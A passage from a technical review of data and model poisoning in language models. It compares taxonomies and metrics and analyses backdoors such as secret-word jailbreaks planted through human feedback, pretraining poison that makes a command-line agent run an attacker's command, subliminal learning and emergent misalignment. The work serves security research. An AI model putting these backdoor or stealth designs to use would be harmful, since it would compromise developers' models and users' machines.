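Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four attacks met this condition, but it is much easier to meet than a high ASR. In the last row, for example, the attack succeeds even if the model only slightly prefers the attacker's answer, so a user might still get the other answer almost half the time.

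The third attack failed, but the backdoor hadn't completely disappeared. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer, because they were trained on only about 5% of the OLMo dataset. So this result doesn't show that safety training would remove the same backdoor from a larger model.

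Souly and colleagues also tested the effect of later training, using Pythia and GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the language-switching backdoor rather than the models from the 250-document experiment. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained these models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the ASR almost to zero for Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

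The German switch is a harmless substitute for dangerous behaviour, and the corrective examples addressed it directly. Real safety training might not address the attacker's behaviour as directly. The two studies also changed different models in different ways, so they don't contradict each other.

A single measurement can also mislead about how quickly a backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in three ways that all gave an ASR of nearly 100%, then continued training on clean text. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 training steps, so which one is more persistent depends on when the researcher stops training.

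### Stealthy inputs and stealthy models

Input stealthiness measures how well poisoned data avoids detection. For images, researchers often measure how visible the change is. For text, they use scores for properties such as grammar, fluency and whether the meaning has stayed the same. Fendley and colleagues average such a score, SF, over *n* triggered test inputs:

$$\text{IS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SF}\big(\mathcal T(x_i)\big)$$

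This formula scores the inputs the model receives in use, but a developer who inspects a dataset sees the training examples. For an attack with an identity trigger, the test inputs are ordinary text and should get a high score even if the poisoned training data is obviously strange. A similar problem arises with the gibberish backdoor, because the test input contains only a short phrase while each training document contains a long stretch of random tokens. Researchers should therefore calculate the score separately for training and test data.

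Poisoned examples can sometimes be detected even when their text looks natural. Wan and colleagues tried a defence that ignores grammar and looks for training examples whose answers the model predicts badly, since a false label is often surprising. Deleting the 6.3% of examples that the model predicted worst removed half of the poison. After retraining, the attack success rate was 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen by 3%.

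How stealthy the same examples were depended on how much the model had trained when the defender looked for them. The 6.3% figure comes from a model that had made two passes through the data. With a model that hadn't yet trained on the data, the defender would have had to delete 22.4% of the dataset to remove half of the poison. After six passes, the model had learned the false labels, and the figure was 53.2%.

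Model stealthiness measures how well the finished model avoids detection, so it applies even when the attacker supplies only weights and the victim never sees any poisoned data. Fendley and colleagues write it as

$$\text{MS}=\gamma(M_p,\mathcal D)$$

The function $\gamma$ runs a detection method on the model with a dataset $\mathcal D$ and returns a value. The less likely the model seems to be poisoned, the closer the value is to 1. One such method, first developed for image classifiers, looks for spectral signatures, unusually strong patterns in the model's internal representations of poisoned data.

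The result depends on which data the detector receives. A researcher who knows the trigger can include triggered inputs in $\mathcal D$ and may see the pattern clearly. A company that has downloaded the model doesn't know the trigger and may have only ordinary text, on which the same model could look clean. A low stealthiness score from the researcher's test therefore doesn't mean the company would catch the backdoor.

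## Other taxonomies and how they divide the attacks

Success rates are useful only for comparing attacks of the same kind, so the attacks have to be sorted first. A good taxonomy gives every attack exactly one place on each axis, such as the attacker's goal or the stage of training, because two people may file an attack differently if it fits in two places. It should also separate attacks that need different defences.

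A taxonomy with two categories, "backdoors" and "attacks on pretraining data", would put Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack in both and have no place for an annotator's attack that makes a model refuse harmless questions of every kind. Its "backdoors" category would also group a secret phrase slipped into a company's instruction data with one trained into a model that the company downloaded, although the company has poisoned data to search for only in the first case.

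These categories overlap because one is defined by what triggers the behaviour and the other by where the attacker gained access. Putting these properties on separate axes avoids the overlap and requires fewer labels. For example, four goals and five training stages require nine labels on two axes, while a tree that branches by goal and then by stage requires twenty endpoints.

### NIST's trees for predictive and generative AI

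*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones. Each type has its own tree of attacks, with the attacker's goals as the main branches. An index at the front gives most types of attack a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. Poisoning appears in the index as follows:

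| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, model poisoning | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning |
| Privacy | None | Backdoor poisoning, "training data attacks" |
| Misuse | No such heading | None |
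| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors only on the predictive side of their taxonomy. They define a clean-label attacker as one who controls training examples but not their labels. For example, an attacker can upload a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software labels it. They don't explain why the generative side has no such class. This may be because pretraining text has no labels, but instruction data does have answers, and Wan and colleagues carried out a clean-label attack on it.

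That attack is also hard to place because it made a text generator misjudge whether texts were positive or negative. Vassilev and colleagues note that people use generative models for predictive tasks like this one. The attack could therefore go in the generative tree because of its model or in the predictive tree because of its task, and only the predictive tree has a clean-label class.

Model poisoning also has separate entries for availability and integrity only on the predictive side. Most of the research behind them concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can send updates that ruin the model or plant a backdoor. The server can try to discard suspicious updates, but a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have that defence. The distinction is therefore useful, but the generative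 tree has no entry for a language model that many participants train together.

The line between targeted and backdoor poisoning is less clear. For predictive systems, a targeted attack changes the output for a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor attacker has to control both training data and test data. An attacker who slants a chatbot's answers about a politician fits neither description, because the attack affects a whole topic and the attacker doesn't control the users' questions. The closest match is subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input that shares certain features. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under targeted attacks.

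For generative systems, their example of a backdoor is a phrase that removes a model's restrictions, and their example of targeted poisoning is a model that writes bad summaries when a query contains a trigger phrase. Both attacks depend on words in the input, so a reader can't tell from these examples which category the slanted chatbot belongs in.

### Poisoning as a supply-chain attack

In the main text, Vassilev and colleagues discuss all poisoning of generative models under supply-chain attacks, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. They cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which pushes developers to gather text from a wide range of sources. Other companies then adapt the finished model without having seen the data. A poisoner can attack the developers through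 the text they gather, or these other companies through the model they adapt.

But the supply-chain heading describes a means of attack, while the other headings in the index describe goals. An attacker can use a poisoned dataset to make a model refuse requests, slant its answers or leak private records. In an undated blog post, two Cisco employees who co-wrote the taxonomy explain that its diagram omits supply-chain attacks because they aren't a violation specific to a model. The index includes them, but lists only model poisoning under that heading. The index therefore classifies a web page that slants a chatbot's answers as an integrity violation, while the text classifies it as a supply-chain attack.

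Grouping attacks by route helps developers choose defences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloaded data against the publisher's file fingerprints. They suggest treating models from elsewhere as untrusted components and limiting the damage their output can do. They also say that defences against poisoning largely overlap between predictive and generative AI. Checking downloads applies to both, but *Neural Cleanse*, which they recommend for predictive systems, carries over less well because it searches for a trigger for each class in turn.

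### What changed from the 2023 edition

The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) is numbered 2023, although NIST published it in January 2024. It already had separate trees and a section on supply-chain attacks, but no index. NIST emphasised the index and the restructured section on generative AI when it announced the new edition.

The fourth goal for generative systems used to be "abuse", which meant repurposing a system for the attacker's objectives. Almost any poisoning attack does that, so a chatbot slanted for propaganda could count as both abuse and a loss of integrity. The 2025 edition replaces abuse with "misuse", in which the attacker gets around the system owner's technical restrictions. A slanted chatbot now counts only as a loss of integrity, unless the owner had tried to prevent that kind of slant.

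The older edition had a single subsection on poisoning generative models. It listed model poisoning as one possible result of scraping web data, although someone who plants a web page doesn't control the model. The new edition separates data poisoning from model poisoning and mentions instruction tuning and human feedback as stages an attacker can poison.

In the earlier edition, Vassilev and colleagues also included files that run malicious code when opened. The 2025 edition has no subsection on these and limits its supply-chain attacks to those that exploit how models learn from data. Its list of attacker capabilities for generative AI also replaces control of source code with control of the model.

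NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, but its web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues lists no successor. According to a June 2025 note on that web page, page x of the report contains an error that NIST will address in a future revision. Page x contains all the index entries for predictive AI and the availability entries for generative AI, so those parts of the table above may change.

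### OWASP, MITRE and the life cycle

OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten major risks for applications built on language models. Entry LLM04 in the 2025 list, "Data and Model Poisoning", covers tampering with data for pretraining, fine-tuning or embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that an application can use to look up documents. It also covers backdoors and malicious code in model files. OWASP calls data poisoning an integrity attack, a label that doesn't fit an attack that only makes a model refuse requests.

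The list is a checklist for developers, and its entries overlap. A poisoned model that a company downloads belongs under both LLM04 and LLM03, which covers the supply chain. This hardly matters to a developer who will read all ten entries, but someone counting attacks of each kind could count that one twice.

ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE, breaks an attack down into steps. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as preparing resources or keeping a foothold in the system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Techniques for poisoning include "Poison Training Data", "Publish Poisoned Datasets" and "Publish Poisoned Models". MITRE sometimes revises these names.

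An attack can therefore have several entries in ATLAS, and the same technique can serve more than one tactic. This suits a security team that wants to know where it could have interrupted an attack. ATLAS also records real incidents. Vassilev and colleagues cite one of these, in which people submitted many similar samples of a type of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that classifiers would mislabel the ransomware.

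The survey by He and colleagues orders attacks by the stage of the life cycle they poison and records the attacker's access to the data and the model. Of the taxonomies here, it shows most clearly how much training follows the attack. But an attack that poisons two stages needs two entries, and so do the successive attackers in the 2026 work on sequential poisoning.

### One attack in every taxonomy

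Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback is a useful test of a taxonomy because it combines an unusual training stage, a secret word and a user who takes part in the attack. Vassilev and colleagues are probably referring to it when they describe a planted phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak. They class jailbreaks as misuse, and their diagram appears to link backdoor poisoning to misuse too, but their index lists only prompt injection under misuse.

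| Taxonomy | Where the attack goes | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Data poisoning of human feedback that plants a backdoor | How the attacker chooses examples; how to measure success |
| NIST, 2023 edition | Backdoor poisoning, with abuse as the goal | That the attacker poisoned human feedback |
| OWASP LLM04 | Poisoned fine-tuning data, with a backdoor | That the goal is misuse; what the attacker knows |
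| MITRE ATLAS | "Poison Training Data", then "Insert Backdoor Trigger" when someone types the word | The training stage; which examples the attacker chose |
| He and colleagues | Preference stage, with partial access to data and none to the model | That the annotator can rank responses but not write them |
| Fendley and colleagues | Chosen requests, an inserted word, harmful answers, data poisoning | The goal, the training stage and the attacker's knowledge |

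The Johns Hopkins scheme by Fendley and colleagues gives the most detail about the attack itself. Someone could design a similar experiment from its entry, but would not learn from it that the poison belongs in preference data. The other taxonomies give more detail about the attacker's circumstances, which a company needs to judge whether the attack could happen to it.

### Three missing axes

The Johns Hopkins scheme specifies the poison set, the trigger function, the poison behaviour and deployment, but not the attacker's goal. Leaving out the goal makes sense because people can observe a model's output but rarely a motive, and the same output can serve several goals. For example, two readers are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot added a web address to its answers than on why somebody wanted it there.

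In a research paper, though, the researchers invent the attacker and choose the motive, so nobody has to guess it. The attacker's goal can also change what a victim should do. A company that finds a shopkeeper's web address in its chatbot's answers can simply remove it. If the address leads to a fake bank login page, the company also has to warn users who may have entered their passwords.

The training stage does appear in the appendix, among the traits that Fendley and colleagues recorded for each paper. They call it the "task for poisoning", and the options are pretraining, fine-tuning, multi-modal, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it runs. Not all of these options are training stages. "Multi-modal" describes the kind of data a model handles, so an attack on the fine-tuning of a model that reads images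 fits both "multi-modal" and "fine-tuning".

They may have kept stages out of the main scheme so that people could use it for other kinds of models too. Image classifiers usually have no preference training, and developers of language models keep adding and reordering stages. But each field could supply its own list of stages, just as each classifier has its own list of labels. Without the stage, a reader can't tell what form the poisoned examples took or how much training the attack had to survive.

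Fendley and colleagues discuss what attackers know about the victim's training procedure and the eventual task, but don't include this knowledge among their specifications or the traits in their appendix. They could have coded it for all 65 papers without a lot of guessing by entering "not stated" where a paper doesn't say what its attacker knows, as many don't. This would also have shown how common the omission is. Knowledge matters for defence because keeping a model's weights secret can hinder an attacker who needs them, like the one in *Poison Frogs*, but not an annotator who dishonestly ranks responses.

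### Two choices under "deployment"

Fendley and colleagues classify an attack's deployment by whether the attacker poisons data or a model, and by whether the attack has an identity trigger, meaning the attacker leaves inputs unchanged once the model is in use. An attacker can combine these choices in any way.

| | Attacker alters inputs in use | Attacker leaves inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Rando and Tramèr's secret word | Yan and colleagues' slanted answers about Joe Biden |
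| Model poisoning | The string "cf" in poisoned pretrained weights | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spun summaries of news about a chosen name |

Fendley and colleagues group the two choices together because both concern how the attack reaches its victim. The attacker has to deliver either data or a model, and may then have to deliver a trigger. This grouping makes sense for outlining a chapter, but "deployment" can't serve as an axis because the two choices are independent. They also call for different defences. A company that trains its own model can inspect the data, whatever the trigger. Filtering strange inputs may stop a trigger that is a secret word, whoever trained the model, but it won't stop one that consists of ordinary questions about Biden.

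Fendley and colleagues also include the identity trigger twice in their scheme, first as a possible trigger function and then under deployment.

### Metrics as objectives

Fendley and colleagues write that their metrics "define the LLM attacker's objectives and the associated criteria for success". This is nearly right for attack success rate. But an attacker who wants to make a model useless has no interest in preserving its clean performance, and one who trains the whole model may not care how much data the attack needs.

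Their wording describes researchers' objectives better than attackers'. Someone who publishes a new attack usually claims that it is harder to detect, needs less data or survives more training than earlier ones. Fendley and colleagues wanted to identify what each paper contributes, so it was reasonable to sort papers by the metric they try to improve. That method is less suited to describing an attacker, who may value a property only because their access is limited. For example, an outsider poisons few documents because writing and placing thousands is hard.

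The term "clean label" shows why the distinction matters. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker can't choose the labels, while Fendley and colleagues use it for poisoned data whose labels a person would accept. An attacker who controls the labels might still choose correct ones to avoid suspicion. In the malware example, the attacker doesn't control the labels, but the antivirus software might still label a file wrongly. If the attacker in Wan and colleagues' attack on instruction data wrote the labels and kept the plausible ones, the attack is clean-label only in Fendley and colleagues' sense. Control over the labels belongs with access, and the share of labels that people accept is a metric.

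### Examples that appear or disappear

Fendley and colleagues' notation also can't represent an attacker adding a newly written document or removing an existing one. Their poisoning function turns one training example into another, so the number of examples stays the same.

An employee might slant a chatbot against a politician by deleting every favourable article about them from the training set. Fendley and colleagues themselves call for research on deleting whole examples, and point out that developers already do something similar when they filter out harmful text. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of data poisoning also omits deletion, mentioning only inserting and modifying training samples.

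### Eight axes

Small changes fix most of these problems. The poison set, trigger and poison behaviour can stay. Deployment splits into two axes, one for what the attacker controls and one for who or what supplies the trigger. Goal, training stage and knowledge are new axes. The last column describes Rando and Tramèr's attack.

| Axis | What to record | Attack on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harm the attacker wants | Misuse |
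| Stage | Where in training the attacker interferes | Preference data |
| Control | What the attacker can add, alter or delete, including the training procedure and weights | Requests and rankings, but not responses |
| Knowledge | What the attacker must know about the model, its training and its eventual task | No need to know the weights |
| Poison set | Which inputs the attacker selects | Harmful requests |
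| Trigger | How inputs change, in training and in use | A secret word, added both times |
| Source of the trigger | The attacker, an unwitting user or the environment | The attacker or an accomplice |
| Poison behaviour | How the output changes | The model complies with the request |

This list excludes metrics because its axes describe an experiment's design, not its results. An identity trigger no longer needs its own entry, since it is one kind of trigger. If the trigger differs between training and use, as in Wallace and colleagues' concealed attack, the entry should give both versions.

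Stage and control are separate axes, although they often go together because anyone can write web pages for pretraining while few people can alter preference data. A supplier who sells a company poisoned instruction data and a contractor who secretly alters the company's instruction-tuning code attack at the same stage but control different things. Checking the data could expose the supplier but would miss the contractor. The trigger and its source can also vary separately, since either an attacker or an ordinary user can set off the length-triggered backdoor. Closing the attacker's account would stop the attacker from triggering it, but ordinary users still could.

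Knowledge is the easiest axis to argue against, because what attackers control sometimes determines what they know. Someone who publishes a poisoned model knows its weights, but may not know what its users will do with it. That matters because an attack that works only on film reviews is of little use against a company that summarises medical notes.

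## Classifying recent and borderline attacks

The eight axes describe Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack on human feedback well. A 2026 attack on agents is harder to describe with them, and in several other cases it's debatable whether anyone is attacking, or whether the attack counts as poisoning.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who can only publish text on the web. The attacker can add documents that make up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, but doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data, the chat template or how the developer will train the model after pretraining. The target is an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. The attacker wants a trigger to make the agent issue one fixed command that lets the attacker run software on the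 user's machine.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. All later training used clean data and consisted of instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, direct preference optimisation on 9,369 pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers.

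The experiments used two triggers. The rare-string trigger is a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such a path may appear in a user's own request.

They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents in which the link between trigger and command appears as a fact. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. The first figure in each cell is Pass@1, the share of single answers that contained the command. The second is Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained it.

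| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, declarations | 0.7% / 13.1% | 10.9% / 51.9% | 50.9% / 92.7% |
| Rare string, declarations | 0.1% / 2.1% | 0.4% / 4.0% | 1.8% / 10.5% |
| Ordinary string, demonstrations | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.1% / 3.2% |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The success rate of roughly 92% in the paper's abstract is a Pass@32 figure, which counts a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts at it produces the command. Someone who makes the request once to the largest model has about a 51% chance of getting the command, which is still alarming. Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that an agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But those encounters will involve different requests from different people,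 rather than repeated attempts at the same request.

That matters for the rare string, because the attack succeeds mostly on a few prompts. In one run of the largest model, about 4% of single answers contained the command. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of producing the command, about 73% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did.

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of request, so some of the difference between 10.5% and 92.7% may come from the requests rather than the triggers. The prompts with the rare string asked for everyday jobs, such as checking files, and excluded requests to download or install something. Those with the ordinary string were setup requests, to which fetching and running a program is a natural response. Clean models never produced the command on either set of prompts, and poisoned models almost never did on everyday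 jobs without a trigger. But the reported controls don't include the same setup requests without the company's name.

The model did learn a general pattern, though. After instruction tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% for file paths that weren't in the poisoned documents and 92.2% for paths that were.

Later training made this backdoor more effective. For the largest model, with the ordinary string and declarations, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the format of a conversation before the backdoor could show. A test straight after pretraining would therefore have badly underestimated this attack. The term "persistence" is misleading here because it suggests that a backdoor can only fade.

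The researchers scored the answers by searching them for the command. A judge model rated 98.5% of a sample of the commands produced with the ordinary string as functional. This is good evidence that the model writes the command, but a real agent might block it or ask the user for permission before running it. Hu and colleagues recommend such checks because they work regardless of the trigger.

### Model size and the number of documents

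With declarations, average success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs overlapped. With the ordinary string, the smallest model's best run reached 30.6%, higher than the middle-sized model's worst run at 24.4%.

All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, roughly 500,000 documents. The trend therefore shows how readily models of different sizes learn a backdoor from the same quantity of data. It doesn't show whether a larger model trained on more text needs more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues answered that question for a simpler backdoor with their figure of 250 documents. The smallest model also trained on 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, so the models differed in more than size.

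Hu and colleagues did run a few trials in which larger models got more data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every one. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results were erratic:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Pass@32 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

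Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data predicts these figures. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs of this attack vary a lot, so the evidence is inconclusive. Still, the figures suggest that a backdoor needs far more than 250 documents if it must survive post-training and produce an exact command.

The claim that the attack still works at a poison rate of 0.0005% also depends on a single run, which used 2,500 documents and gave a Pass@32 of 1.4% and a Pass@1 of 0.07%. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they tested only three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for that. They acknowledge that confirming it would take a much larger training budget.

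### The agent attack on eight axes

| Axis | Rare string | Ordinary string |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Loss of integrity, with further harm to follow | The same |
| Stage | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Control | Can add documents, but not alter or delete any | The same |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the model or its training | The same, but must know something about the target's file paths |
| Poison set | New documents in training; any command-line request in use | New documents in training; requests that mention such a path in use |
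| Trigger | Added in training and in use | Added in training only |
| Source of the trigger | The attacker, through something the agent reads | An unwitting user |
| Poison behaviour | A fixed command | A fixed command |

The attacker's goal is hard to classify because the command fetches a program from the attacker's server. Without touching the model again, the attacker could steal files one week, a loss of privacy, and delete them the next, a loss of availability. "Integrity" describes what happens to the model, but a company assessing the risk would care more about what the program does. The poisoned behaviour is specific enough for a text search to detect, but the harm depends on which program the attacker chooses to serve.

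The entry for knowledge slightly understates what the attacker has to know. The attacker doesn't need to know the model, but has to guess that somebody will turn it into a command-line agent. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. The researchers put them there themselves, but they cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues which found that poisoned content can enter realistic pipelines for collecting web pages.

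The poison set is a worse fit, because the attacker writes new documents and doesn't select any from the clean dataset.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

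Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training. Training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised this to as much as 50.4% when they used the model's default system prompt in both training and testing. The same adapter tested without a system prompt reached 12.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate rose to as much as 97.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter. Their title is a little too sweeping, though, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the original study didn't find the effect when teacher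 and student came from different starting models.

These experiments are hard to classify because the scheme describes a poisoned example by its input and output, and here neither shows that the example is poisoned. A reviewer would accept every list of numbers, so human label disagreement would be zero, and no function that scores text for topic or sentiment could pick out the poison set. The poisoned lists differ from clean ones in which model wrote them and under what instructions, so the entry for the poison set has to record where the data came from.

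The system prompt also behaves much like a trigger. When Nief and colleagues switched off the adapter at only the word "Qwen" in that prompt, most of the effect disappeared. But the prompt was the model's default and nobody had chosen it as a trigger, so this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense.

Subliminal learning is better understood as a way for data to influence a model than as a kind of attack. A developer who trains a small model on a larger one's output, as many do to save money, could pass on a trait by accident. It becomes data poisoning when someone supplies the data to pass on the trait deliberately. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the effect into an attack that works across model families and whose success depends on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned, not their number. The taxonomy should list the attacker's required knowledge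 separately for the two versions, because an attacker who relied on the original effect would have to know which model the victim starts from.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational caused it.

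The change in behaviour is much broader than the examples that caused it. The political slant in Chen and colleagues' experiments also spread from one topic to others, but the later answers had the same leaning as the training answers. In this case, a tester who checked the model only on programming would miss most of the change.

How to measure a poisoning attack depends on what the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker poisons a company's model so that it writes insecure code, and the model also starts giving toxic answers to general questions. The toxic answers are an unwanted side effect that might expose the attack, so they count against clean performance. If another attacker uses the same data to ruin the model's behaviour in general, the toxic answers are the poison behaviour and count towards the attack success rate. The data, the training and the resulting model could be identical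 in both cases, so the right metric can't be worked out from them. This is a good reason to give the attacker's goal its own axis in the taxonomy.

Insecure code did much less harm when the researchers presented it as educational, so the poison isn't in the code alone. Fendley and colleagues' label function $\mathcal L(y)$ can't express this because it takes only the answer as its input. A defender who scanned only the code for flaws would also treat the two datasets alike.

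Like subliminal learning, emergent misalignment is an effect that an attacker could exploit. A company might accidentally cause something similar by fine-tuning a model on its own badly written code, and calling that an attack would lead investigators to search for an attacker who doesn't exist. If someone did plant the data, the entry for poison behaviour should describe what the attacker intended, and researchers should report any wider effects separately.

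### Poisoning by deletion

Someone could also slant a chatbot by only deleting training data. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 articles about a politician, 6,000 favourable and 4,000 unfavourable. If a contractor deletes 5,000 of the favourable ones, the unfavourable share rises from 40% to 80%, although every remaining article is genuine.

The usual metrics don't detect this attack. The poison rate is zero because the dataset contains no poisoned examples, nobody would dispute the labels, and the text is as natural as it was before. Inspecting the data wouldn't help either, because the attack removes articles instead of adding or changing them. To notice it, the defender would need an older copy of the dataset or some idea of how many favourable articles to expect.

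The form Fendley and colleagues used to code papers has an option for deletion, but their notation doesn't. A simple fix is to report both the share of the whole dataset and the share of the relevant material that the attacker removed. In this example the second share is 50%, while the first could be tiny.

Deletion also requires different access from most attacks on training data. Anyone can publish a web page, but removing other people's pages from a dataset normally requires working for the developer or a supplier. An attacker who writes the rules for a data filter might be able to delete pages unnoticed, because developers expect a filter to remove data.

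This clearly belongs under data poisoning, since someone changes the training data to control the model's behaviour. It differs from a developer's ordinary filtering because the contractor acts without the knowledge of the developer, who has the authority to decide what the model learns. A developer's filter can still slant a model by accident. The politician example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would have to delete.

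### Associations between features

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 job references, half for women and half for men. In each group, half the references praise the person's leadership. The attacker then changes some of the references as follows.

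| Kind of reference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women, leadership praised | 250 | 150 |
| Women, leadership not praised | 250 | 350 |
| Men, leadership praised | 250 | 350 |
| Men, leadership not praised | 250 | 150 |

There are still 500 references for women and 500 that praise leadership, so checking either total reveals nothing. Mohus and colleagues measure the change with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated features. If the features were unrelated before the attack, it becomes

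$$\text{MCC}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{u(1-u)\,v(1-v)}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the frequencies of the two features, and $\varepsilon$ is the change in the share of examples that have both. In this example, $u$ and $v$ are 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is −0.1, so the correlation falls from 0 to −0.4.

Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by what a defender who knew the statistics of the clean dataset would have to check. Deletion is on the lowest level because the defender could notice it by counting the examples. Changing the frequency of one feature is on the next level, and changing an association between two features is above that. With 1,000 features, the defender would have to compare 499,500 pairs. In practice, the defender may not have a clean copy to compare with, and the attacker could choose a feature that nobody has recorded.

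The attacker knows the training dataset but not the model. Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, using datasets of faces and recipes, and report that it changed the associations without visible loss of quality. They suggest that language models are vulnerable too, but didn't show this. They state that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models assume access to the training process or control over it. That isn't true of text generators, since Souly and colleagues, whose work they cite, changed only training data.

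On most axes this is ordinary data poisoning. The trouble is with the poison behaviour, because no single output counts as a success. A reference for a woman that doesn't mention leadership may be perfectly fair. With a politically slanted chatbot, a researcher can at least score each answer for hostility and take the average. Here the success function has to take a whole collection of outputs:

$$\mathcal F(y'_1,\dots,y'_n)$$

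For instance, a researcher could have the model write 1,000 reference letters and calculate the correlation between gender and praise for leadership. An attack success rate wouldn't mean much here, so the researcher should report how much the correlation changed, alongside the same figure for a clean model.

### Retrieval databases and chatbots that learn from users

In some applications, a model looks up documents in a database before it answers. An attacker who adds a hostile article about a politician to the database may slant the model's answers without altering its training.

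Researchers are inconsistent about whether corrupting the data a model retrieves counts as poisoning. Fendley and colleagues exclude attacks on systems built around a language model, but their coding form lists retrieval-augmented generation as something an attacker can poison. They don't explain this option, which may refer to attacks that alter the weights of a model used for retrieval. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites an attack on an agent's memory or retrieval database in its discussion of post-training data poisoning, although such an attack doesn't have to involve training.

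It makes more sense to treat retrieval poisoning as a separate but related type of attack to model poisoning. A company can undo retrieval poisoning by cleaning the database, whereas fixing a poisoned model requires changing its weights or replacing it. The poison rate also means little for retrieval, because one article can control an answer if the search ranks it at the top. The same web page could enter a database today and a training set next year, in which case it needs two entries in the taxonomy.

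Chatbots that learn from their users show why the distinction between poisoning and test-time attacks should depend on whether the model trains on the attacker's input, not on the attacker's access to the system. Fendley and colleagues review an experiment in which Weeks and colleagues (2023) held toxic conversations with chatbots and then trained the chatbots on them. The chatbots became toxic to a degree that the researchers could control. An attacker who does this only types into a finished product, as in a test-time attack, but the attack becomes data poisoning when the company trains on the conversation.

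### Editing weights directly

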